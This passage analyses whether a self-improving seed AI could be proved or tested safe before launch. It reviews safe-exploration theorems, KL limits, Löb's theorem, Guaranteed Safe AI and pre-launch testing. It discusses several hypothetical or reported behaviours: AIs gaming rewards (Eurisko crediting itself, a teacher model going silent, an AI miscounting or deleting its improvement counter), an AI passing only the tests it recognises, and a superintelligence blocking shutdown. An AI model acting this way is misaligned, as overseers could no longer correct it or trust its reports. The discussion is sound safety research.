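*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains why an AI might need help. In one world, action A earns a reward of 1 every round, but using action B even once leaves the AI with no reward forever. In a second world, the effects of A and B are swapped. An AI that doesn't know which world it is in can't be sure of avoiding this trap, and trying both actions to find out would trigger it. Most theorems about learning assume either that no mistake is permanent or that permanent mistakes during training are acceptable.

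Kosoy gives the AI an advisor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, has at least a small chance *ε* of taking the best long-term action. The AI keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

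The theorem compares the AI with the best possible policy, a higher standard than the advisor's own performance. Where every action is harmless, even an advisor who chooses at random qualifies. As the AI plans further ahead, its average loss per round approaches zero. If it plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the upper bound on this loss falls to a tenth, while the number of times it has to ask the advisor grows only tenfold.

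The formula gives much weaker assurance for any particular case. Consider an example with 100 hypotheses, ten actions, an *ε* of 0.1 and recoverable mistakes that cost about one round's reward. If an unspecified constant is set to 1, the limit on the loss falls below 1% of the maximum only when the AI plans about 2 × 10²² rounds ahead. At one round per second, that is roughly 40,000 times the age of the universe. The AI might do far better than this limit, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

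In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an AI only by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances in each round. Tiny differences per round therefore compound. A mentor who is 99.999% safe in each round has a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without catastrophe, while an AI that is 99.99% safe has a 37% chance.

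Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI must either keep asking the mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is a mentor whose policy belongs to a class that an AI could learn if no mistake were permanent. Both the AI's shortfall and its rate of asking can then approach zero over a long enough run. An algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor.

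### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) has the most general of these results but the weakest guarantee about timing. It allows what happens next to depend on the world's entire history, so the AI need never see the same situation twice. The AI considers many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold *β*, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. It asks a human mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

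Cohen and Hutter prove that the AI eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of it consulting the mentor approaches zero. The AI can also do better than the mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, and the AI learns to favour the larger one.

They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic AI will probably not cause any event that has never happened before, even if nobody told it to avoid that event. For every such event *E*, the AI considers a model that matches the real world until *E* happens and then gives no reward ever again. Because *E* hasn't happened yet, the AI has no evidence against this model. If *β* is high enough to include it, any plan that causes *E* has a worst case of zero, so the AI chooses another plan or asks. The chance that it ever causes *E* without the mentor is at most

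(1 − *β*) / (*c_E* · *w*),

where *w* is the AI's initial belief in the true model and *c_E* is how much less it believes the version where *E* is fatal. If *w* is 0.001 and *c_E* is 0.01, keeping the risk below 5% requires a *β* of 0.9999995. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise *w* and relax this.

The word "eventually" is a serious weakness, because the theorem sets no date by which the AI has to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make such a deadline impossible in general. The theorem also compares the AI with the mentor from the AI's current situation. If the AI has already ruined the world, the mentor could do nothing with the ruins either, so the AI still matches the mentor perfectly. This would be a failure under the criterion, which compares the two starts from launch.

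Respect for precedent protects people from new disasters, but almost everything Yudkowsky wanted from the Transition Guide would also be new. Nobody has uploaded a person or ended ageing, so the pessimistic AI would probably refuse to do either until a person had done it first. This is safe, but it leaves the hardest steps to a human start.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

Developers of language models already use a rough form of this caution. They train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from the original predictor. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average strength of the evidence in the new model's actions that they came from it and not from the predictor. A quantilizer's divergence from the human distribution is at most ln(1/*q*).

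Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why such a guarantee may fail. An AI with a finite KL divergence from a person can't take any action that the person would never take. But the AI is kept close to an imitation of the person, and the imitation can't rule the action out. If a person would never press a certain button and the imitation gives pressing it a chance of one in ten thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may press it 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the person would then be infinite, even though it stayed well within its limit relative to the imitation.

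More data about people doesn't solve the problem in new situations. Suppose an ideal imitator considers every computer program that might describe a person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some new event happens, then pursues the AI's reward by any means. If the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can lower the twin's weight relative to the original's. After the event, the AI can behave like the twin for a one-off penalty of about 20 bits, however decent the people in the data were. Cohen and colleagues also prove that there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

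As in the proof about precedent, the mechanism is that past data can't rule out a hypothesis that differs only after something new happens. A pessimistic AI avoids the new event because of that hypothesis, while an AI that only has to stay near an imitator can use the hypothesis as permission.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget, measured in nats. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. A blank reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, continuing it used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher had moderate success with the same strategy. When another language model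 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the trained teacher 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

This is evidence for a weaker claim than the theorem. Training amplified a simple behaviour that real teachers would hardly ever show, but the model didn't discover a new situation and take control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the full failure.

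One proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If even one of those models gives an action zero probability, the AI can't take it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the AI asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model of the person stays among the plausible ones, requiring the AI to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person.

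Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or even a good approximation, for a realistic system. The AI might also need help indefinitely. The theorem limits the sum of the cubes of its chances of asking for help at each step, which permits a chance of 1/√*t* at step *t*. At that rate, it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop entirely.

### One launch, no records and no ordinary human baseline

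Applying these theorems to a seed AI raises problems that more computing power can't fix. Programmers would need about 300 independent launches without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. They have one launch, and they may not survive a failure.

There are also no records of what happens after a hard takeoff. In Laroche and colleagues' method, every action after the takeoff would have a count of zero, so the program would copy people. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm would return "No Solution Found", and an AI with a mentor would keep asking the mentor. None of them could then do worse than people, because people would be making the decisions. This is sensible behavior for a program, but it gives no reason to launch a seed AI instead of choosing a human start.

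Often, there would be no human policy to copy, because people have habits for familiar tasks like answering emails and treating patients but not for dividing up the Solar System. A mentor asked how to do that would have to invent an answer, possibly under pressure. If the AI made a million decisions a day and asked a mentor about one in a thousand, the mentor would need about a week of round-the-clock work to answer one day's questions at ten minutes each.

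The human baseline would also be much worse over a whole future than over a single action. An ordinary action may have an expected harm of only 0.001 because other people can object, intervene or repair the damage. These checks would not constrain someone with absolute power. If a human start has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the limit on the risk from a quantilizer that chooses among whole human-led futures is 100% at *q* = 0.1, which guarantees nothing, and 20% at *q* = 0.5, which is still twice the human risk. Nobody could build this quantilizer anyway, because there is no data on such futures from which to estimate how likely each one is.

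Except for the quantilizer, these methods depend on a reward or a measure of catastrophe that somebody has already chosen. Like the copying argument, they can't show that the choice was right. The theorems also describe a learning algorithm that stays as its designers wrote it, whereas a seed AI would rewrite its own.

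## What a proof before launch would have to establish

Anyone offering a proof about a seed AI would have to justify their measure of success, cover every later version of the program and predict the effects on everyone. They would also have to establish something about the people who might have led instead.

### Five links

The criterion would follow if programmers could prove that the AI will produce an outcome worth at least *b*, and that nobody in the comparison class would have produced one worth more than *b*. Each row of the table gives one requirement for such a proof and describes an AI that meets every requirement except that one.

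| Link | What the proof must establish | An AI that fails only here |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The written goal ranks outcomes as the chosen standard does | Fills the world with smiling faces |
| Self-modification | Every later version keeps that goal | Behaves well for a thousand versions, then drops part of the goal |
| World model | The AI's predictions are accurate enough for its plans to work | Cures a disease with a drug that makes the next generation infertile |
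| Code and hardware | The machine does what the program in the proof does | Works out the right plan, then carries out a different one because of a memory fault |
| Human start | No person or group would have done better than *b* | Produces a world worth 70 when a careful council would have reached 80 |

A gap in any row breaks the guarantee, and small doubts add up. If programmers are 95% sure of each of the five rows, and the rows are independent, they can be only 77% sure of all five.

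Most proposals work on some of these links and leave out the human start altogether.

### From outcomes to intentions

Yudkowsky's 2001 criterion was about results. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes to the AI's code, but it covered only how the AI chooses its actions. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explicitly give up on guaranteeing the outcome and hope to guarantee only what the AI is trying to do, given what it knows.

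Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Someone who inspected its code could see that it searched for winning positions, but not that it would beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It lost a match to him in 1996, and an improved version won in 1997. Both versions were trying to win, so inspecting the machine's aims can't show whether it will do at least as well as Kasparov, which is what the criterion requires.

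The narrower guarantee is still useful because an AI with the right aims can learn from a failed plan and try something else, but if a rewrite damages its aims, it may have no reason to repair them. Yudkowsky and his co-authors expect that an AI may need to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophe. For a 99% chance of doing so, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million. For a billion changes, it would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

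Nobody can get that kind of confidence by judging each change separately. A proof method might provide it, because every change that a sound method approves is safe. Computer chips are also almost perfectly predictable, so Yudkowsky and colleagues think strong proofs about an AI's code may be possible even though proofs about the outside world are not.

They also give a reason to expect an AI to protect its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. Most AIs should likewise refuse changes to their goals, provided they can predict what the changes will do. But an AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent has to predict the behavior of a mind that can think of things the current AI can't.

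### Why an AI can't simply trust its successor

Yudkowsky announced a formal study of this problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Marcello Herreshoff had looked for AIs that would approve building similar AIs, which would in turn approve building others like them, repeating like tiles on a floor. The simplest design failed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

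Suppose version 1 of an AI uses a proof system called *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of reasoning. It acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to replace itself with version 2, a faster program that uses *T* and follows the same rule. Version 1 can't examine every future action of version 2, so it reasons in general terms:

1. Version 2 will act only after proving in *T* that the action is safe.
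2. So if version 2 takes an action, *T* proves that the action is safe.
3. So the action is safe.

The last step assumes that whatever *T* proves about safety is true. Version 1 cannot prove this assumption because, by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *X*, then *X* is true" only if *T* can prove *X* itself.

To see why, let *X* be "this button is safe to press", and suppose *T* can prove that if it proves the button safe, the button is safe. Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to itself, so let *S* be the sentence "If *T* proves this sentence, the button is safe." *T* can then reason as follows:

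1. Suppose *T* proves *S*.
2. *T* can check proofs, so it also proves that it proves *S*.
3. *S* says that if *T* proves *S*, the button is safe. Combining this with line 2, *T* proves that the button is safe.
4. *T* is reliable about the button, so the button is safe.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if *T* proves *S*, the button is safe. That is exactly what *S* says, so *T* has now proved *S*.
6. By lines 2 and 3, *T* proves that the button is safe.

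The argument uses no facts about the button, so it would also work for a button that destroyed the Earth. A system that could prove its own reliability about safety would therefore prove every action safe. If *T* is reliable, it can't prove that it is, so version 1 can't approve version 2.

Version 2 may be safe. The programmers may also have good reasons to trust *T*, just as mathematicians trust arithmetic without proving its consistency from within arithmetic. But version 1 follows a rule that requires a proof, so it has to keep its present design or find another way to justify the change.

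Limiting the AI to short proofs does not help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *φ*[*k*] be a claim that contains a number *k*. Suppose the system can prove, for every *k* above some value, that if *φ*[*k*] has a proof of length at most *k*, then *φ*[*k*] is true. Then for every large enough *k*, *φ*[*k*] has a proof of length at most *k*.

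This result can be useful elsewhere. The paper describes a program that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other player will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself and can search far enough, it finds the proof and both cooperate. The reasoning is harmless there because finding the proof makes the claim true, whereas finding a proof that a button is safe doesn't make the button safe.

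### Partial solutions and their costs

One way around the obstacle is to have version 2 use *T* and version 1 use *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. Version 1 can then approve version 2, but version 2 can approve only a version 3 that uses a proof system weaker than *T*. Each rewrite therefore drops to a system that can prove less, and an AI that starts a hundred levels up can rewrite itself only about a hundred times.

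Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried leaving the level as an unspecified number, *κ*, so that every version could use the same rules. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant explains that an AI of this kind never learns anything about *κ* and can always build another like itself. But each act of trust still lowers *κ* by one inside the proof, so the AI can't prove how far its trust extends.

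Programmers could instead install a proof checker that no later version of the AI may alter. The AI would obey the checker without having to prove it reliable. But it could never improve the checker's logic, and the rule would have to cover every way the AI might create or influence another mind.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents know only true things, hold no contradictory beliefs and need strong evidence for what they believe, but they don't always know whether they know something. This last property blocks line 2 of the argument about the button, where *T* proves that it has a proof. An AI that reasoned this way might know that a successor was safe without knowing that it knew, which would be a problem if its rules required it to report its reasons.

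The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that an AI that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Progress since then has been slow. *Tiling agents*, a LessWrong index of work on the problem, includes a 2018 post on why one probabilistic approach is hard and 2024 appeals by the researcher Abram Demski for funding and collaborators.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some simple results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. The agents use updateless decision theory, so they choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation.

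If an agent chooses its whole policy at once and rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any policy that involves rewriting, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good. Demski and colleagues find this proof unsatisfying because an agent that settles every future choice in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

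Choosing one action at a time is more realistic but can go wrong. In the researchers' example, an agent presses a red or green button twice, but forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. Both selves may therefore press red and get $5 instead of $10. To prove that this kind of agent trusts itself, the researchers first have to assume that it never fails in this way, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They also say that results of this kind are still far from offering significant practical advice.

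Even a complete solution would establish only one part of what the proof needs. An AI that cares only about paperclips could rightly trust all its successors. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expects the typical unFriendly AI to change itself haphazardly until it learns how to protect its values, which then stay fixed forever. Getting an AI's aims right at the start matters more when the AI is better at preserving them.

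An upload would not need a proof before modifying their own mind, so Löb's theorem would not stop them. But ordinary human judgement isn't reliable enough for a billion modifications. The upload would probably end up with different values or stop after far fewer modifications. A working proof method would therefore give a seed AI an advantage over this kind of human start.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

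A different result, Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, might seem to make any proof of safety impossible. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it would ever launch a missile. If one could, we could write a new program that runs any program *P* where it can't reach the missile controls, then launches a missile if *P* finishes. Checking the new program would reveal whether *P* finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program.

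Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any possible program will behave as required. Programmers who want to launch a seed AI need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program to make the proof easier. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, though the proof took enormous work and ran to about 200,000 lines.

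A checker can answer "safe" when it finds a proof and "don't know" otherwise. If its logic is sound, it never approves a dangerous program, although it turns down some safe ones. A seed AI that used this checker on its successors would miss some improvements, but this is a fairly small loss if the AI needs to be trustworthy more than it needs to be as clever as possible.

Rice's theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. This helps little in practice, because even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states.

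### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed plan for proofs about an AI's effects on the world. In this plan, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The verifier might prove that the AI always meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

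One of their examples is an AI that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The table compares it with what a seed AI would need.

| Part | DNA screening | A seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How a molecule's structure relates to disease | Everything the AI might affect, including how people react |
| Specification | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins | Produce an outcome at least as good as any human start |
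| Verifier | Shows that the risk from an approved sequence is below a set limit | Shows that the AI and all its successors meet the specification |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would provide. The lowest level for world models is to have none. Higher levels include simulators that nobody can inspect and, further up, models formally verified against the laws of physics. The most ambitious approach proves that the AI is safe in every possible world, so it needs no world model. The highest level of specification would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read.

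Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people can inspect that program. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof. The programmers would need to trust only the checker, and would not have to understand the AI or even the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns little about the outside world.

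Present AI safety testing has been compared to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory eventually brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory helps. But engineers developed that theory while bridges were collapsing, and after a hard takeoff nobody could study the failure and build a better AI.

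### Objections and replies

The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps still gives confidence of at least

(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*.

If the chance of error is 0.1% each day, the chance of running without an error is 69% over a year and under 3% over ten years. The formula gives a useful guarantee for an AI that runs for a week, but not for one that shapes the whole future.

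They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate enough models are possible. This doesn't quite follow. The AI needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to rule out every harmful one. An AI could therefore know enough to take over a country without anyone knowing enough to prove that it won't.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions visible so others can challenge them. In replying this way, they give a good reason to build such models, but they also concede that if adequate models are impossible, guarantees probably are too.

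People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model list a range of things each person might do, without predicting which they will do, and that the verifier check the AI against all of them. This keeps the model understandable, but if the list includes everything people might do, hardly any useful plan will pass.

The specification may also leave something out, and an AI that pursues it hard may exploit the omission. To reduce this risk, Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, after which it has no reason to push further. An AI could satisfy "as good as a human start" in this way, unlike "as good as possible", but someone would have to specify how good a human start would be.

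Software that has been proved correct can also fail on a real machine. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs down to sensors and processors, with designs that reveal tampering. Those proofs would rely on physics, and physics alone can't settle questions such as whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer depends on facts about human cells.

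One precaution is to switch the AI off or hand over to a simpler backup if the world model turns out to be wrong. Another is to approve the AI for a limited time and check it again before allowing it to continue. Both are sensible for a power grid. But if we assume a hard takeoff, a superintelligent AI could prevent both, so the original proof would have to cover everything the AI did after launch.

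Since 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a related programme with £59 million. Recent progress in AI has helped the verifier most. In July 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system had written machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But better provers don't supply a world model or a specification, and nobody has published a model that comes close to covering how eight billion people would react to a superintelligence.

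Narrower proofs could still be worth having. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places. Such devices would make waiting safer by reducing the danger from other projects, and they don't require predicting the whole future.

### Adding the human start

A Guaranteed Safe AI has to meet a standard of acceptable risk that society sets, ideally after public discussion. Meeting that standard would not show that the AI does no worse than a human start, because a lower risk does not imply a better outcome. An AI that did almost nothing could meet the standard and still be far worse than a human council that took more risks and achieved more.

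The plan could in principle include a human comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that refer to things that never happen, such as how a group of wise people would have judged an outcome. Programmers could add what those people would have achieved if they had taken the lead. The world model would then have to predict how they would behave with absolute power, and there is no evidence about how they would.

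Caution makes the comparison harder for the AI to pass. The verifier has to assume that people react to the AI in the least helpful way the model allows in order to guarantee its result, and that they behave as well as the model allows in order to put an upper limit on the human start. Suppose the AI would usually reach 85 but can guarantee only 60, while the human start would usually reach 50 but might reach 95. The AI fails because 60 is below 95, although it would probably do much better than the human start.

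Programmers might do better to prove something about the difference between the two starts, since unknowns that affect both equally would cancel out. The LessWrong discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a type of AI that fits this approach, called a meliorizer, which starts with a fallback policy and changes it only to improve on it, without trying to find the best policy.

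If the fallback is to hand the lead to the council, a meliorizer keeps the lead only when it can prove that keeping it is at least as good as handing it over. The proof doesn't have to put a number on either outcome, but the AI still needs a model of what the council would do. If it lacks that model and can't find a proof, it hands over the lead, and people have gained nothing from building it.

### Improving the odds without a guarantee

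Goertzel and Pitt conclude in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that nobody is likely to prove an AI Friendly. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. A proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, but philosophers have argued about morality for centuries. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal description of them too, and physicists don't yet have a complete and consistent theory.

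They add that strong certainty about minds far more intelligent than our own seems implausible. This is an intuition more than an argument, and it doesn't always hold. A weak chess player can be certain that a grandmaster-level program will make only legal moves, because its code allows no others. But "legal" is much easier to define than "good for people", so the example gives little reason to think the criterion can be met.

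Goertzel and Pitt would accept an AI that is significantly more likely than not to be Friendly. They want developers to build AIs that can learn ethics from several sources, including past cases, other people's feelings, explicit rules and habit. They also want teachers to follow the principles they teach and suit their lessons to the AI's stage of development. In their OpenCog project, they planned to have human players teach characters in a game and reward or correct the characters' behaviour.

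They also recommend giving the AI a stable hierarchy of goals and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They say developers should connect AI to the "Global Brain", the combined intelligence of people and computers on the internet, encourage agreement between people with different views, and create a community of AIs that support one another. They want ethical theory and AI to advance together, and advanced AI to arrive sooner rather than later.

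Several of these ideas depend on the links that a proof would have to cover. Goertzel and Pitt admit that giving an AI explicit goals doesn't guarantee that it will pursue them, because other processes in the AI may interfere. But a partial fix can still help. If slower self-improvement gives teachers time to correct a mistake, it makes success more likely even if nobody can prove that the AI is safe.

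They don't think copying human psychology is the safest method. Like Yudkowsky, they worry that people abuse power. They add that human empathy depends on having a body and a childhood, so it may not survive in a mind without them. This is also a reason to doubt the safety of the human start used as the baseline, at least when that start is an upload.

Even if all nine methods work, they can't prove that an AI meets the criterion. Goertzel and Pitt say nobody can estimate how much their methods would improve the odds. If the methods raised an AI's chance of success from 50% to 70%, they would be extremely valuable, but a council with a 10% risk of failure would still be safer. The AI could qualify only under the fallback clause, if the dangers of waiting or of using the council were large enough.

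Their advice to hurry depended on the state of AI in 2012. They wanted to develop AI and its ethics together before people with little interest in ethics had enough computing infrastructure to build AI by brute force. Several companies now have that infrastructure, so it is too late to build a seed AI before it exists, and hurrying would only leave less time to work on the proof.

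## What tests before launch can show

Even if programmers can't prove that an AI will do as well as a human start, they can watch how it behaves before they launch it. In 2001 Yudkowsky planned to test the AI's judgement, teach it more about Friendliness than it seemed to need, and slow its self-improvement so that people could keep up.

### Wisdom tournaments

Yudkowsky thought people developed much of their wisdom by correcting for their faults. Scientists insist on experiments because people fool themselves, and he suspected that most moral philosophy began as a correction for selfishness. An AI built without these faults might never develop the corrections, which would leave it without a safeguard if its reasoning went wrong in a way nobody had planned for.

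A wisdom tournament deliberately introduces faults. The AI solves a problem, then solves it again "with half your brain tied behind your back". The faults might include false facts, bad moral advice, random changes to the AI's software, unreliable simulated hardware or an urge to kill. An AI that still acts well has shown some ability to cope with faults, perhaps including ones that arise naturally.

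Unlike a person, an AI can suppress its memory of a solution and attempt the same problem many times. For example, an AI that has learned to treat its own design as possibly mistaken could suppress that lesson, encounter a flaw in its design, and see whether it would have learned the lesson on its own. To pass, it has to find a general method that uses no more advance knowledge of the answer than its programmers had when they solved the problem. Otherwise it could pass by adding a rule that returns the known answer.

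The hardest tests involve "philosophy-breakers", discoveries that overturn a whole moral outlook. Yudkowsky wrote that he had been through several without preparation and was still altruistic. He wanted to test an AI until everyone agreed that it was more likely than he or any other human candidate to handle the next one. This comes close to testing the criterion, but the human evidence is one man's account of his own character. That evidence is also biased, because someone whose altruism had collapsed would be much less likely to write a book about Friendly AI.

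Running a damaged AI with an urge to kill is dangerous, and Yudkowsky was not sure how to do it safely. His best idea was for the AI to imagine the damaged version as a "shadowself". The AI would see all the shadowself's thoughts without revealing any of its own, and would stop the shadowself if it began trying to escape. He wanted one layer of safeguards to handle problems twice as bad as anyone expects, and a second layer to handle problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, he thought the programmers should give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently.

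An AI that runs its own tournament also reports the result, so the programmers can trust the result only if they already trust the AI. Yudkowsky reserved tournaments about Friendliness for mature AIs, and thought young ones should practise only on ordinary reasoning and leave their goals alone. A tournament of this kind might well make a sound AI wiser, but it is much less useful for finding out whether an AI is sound.

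### Extra Friendliness and the improvements counter

An AI has "supersaturated Friendliness" when it has as much of the structure and content of Friendliness as a mind of its intelligence can usefully represent. Yudkowsky thought this was feasible for a nonprofit. For companies that might eventually build a seed AI, he recommended keeping the structure one step ahead of what the AI needed and teaching the tenth of the content that gave nine tenths of the benefit. He admitted that a company following this advice would have a lot left to do if a hard takeoff began unexpectedly.

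Takeoff could begin at any stage of the teaching, because it depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting code, not on how much it has learned about Friendliness. Yudkowsky therefore wanted every self-improving program to count its own improvements and slow down if too many went unreviewed.

| Improvements since the last review | Response |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | None, because this is a normal day |
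| 10,000 | The system sends the programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | The AI stops improving itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down |

The system checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could make many improvements in an hour. The programmers would also explain the limit to an AI advanced enough to understand its goals. Growth without outside guidance might make the AI less Friendly, so when the count reaches 50,000, the value the AI places on further growth drops from +1,000 to −100, and at 51,000 to −10,000. The AI then has a reason to stop, but no reason to undo what it has already done.

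Yudkowsky called the basic counter makeshift. It counts improvements without measuring their quality, and an AI might reach general intelligence within the first 50,000 improvements. A primitive AI might also delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug.

An AI could also miscount its own improvements. Eurisko, Lenat's early self-improving program, produced a rule that earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable idea. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it. An AI that learned to record ten improvements as one could make half a million before the brake stopped it.

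Even if the brake works, people still have to use the pause well. Five programmers would need about a month to read 50,000 changes at a minute each, and reading the changes one at a time might not reveal their combined effect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI takes *n* tests and never fails. If its true failure rate is *π*, the chance of this is (1 − *π*)*ⁿ*. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in twenty:

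(1 − *π*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. The approximation, called the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
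| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

The last row shows the reliability each change would need in the earlier example of an AI that rewrites itself a million times. A computer running a thousand tests a second would finish 300 million in three and a half days, so the number of tests need not be the main obstacle.

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for a 1% limit on the failure rate from about 300 to about 470. If the programmers then repair the fault, they have a different AI and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

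The tests also have to be independent. If 300 tests are really ten scenarios with the names changed, and the AI always responds to a given scenario in the same way, the programmers have run ten tests and the limit is 26%.

A clean record may also mean that nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no reports of harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If graders notice only a fraction *d* of the AI's failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after *n* clean tests becomes 3/(*dn*). After 300 clean tests, the limit is 2% if graders notice half of the failures and 10% if they notice a tenth.

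### Why a launch is unlike the tests

The formula applies to a launch only if the launch resembles the tests. During testing, the AI can't do much harm and the programmers can switch it off. After a hard takeoff, neither would be true. The AI might also have rewritten itself a million times by then, so the programmers would have tested only an early version of it.

A capable AI may be able to tell a test from real use. Yudkowsky describes a "Bayesian Boundary", beyond which an AI understands its programmers so well that it can anticipate anything they tell it. He worried that they could then no longer teach it by talking to it. They would also have trouble testing it, because an AI that can anticipate their instructions can presumably anticipate their tests.

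Suppose the programmers think there is a 10% chance that their AI is deceptive. A deceptive AI passes the tests it recognises and fails the rest, while an honest one always passes. The table gives the chance that the AI is deceptive after it has passed 300 tests.

| Share of tests that a deceptive AI recognises | Chance that it passes all 300 | Chance that the AI is deceptive, given that it passed |
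|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the AI gets slightly better at spotting tests, the tests become nearly worthless. Running more tests would help in the middle row but not in the last row.

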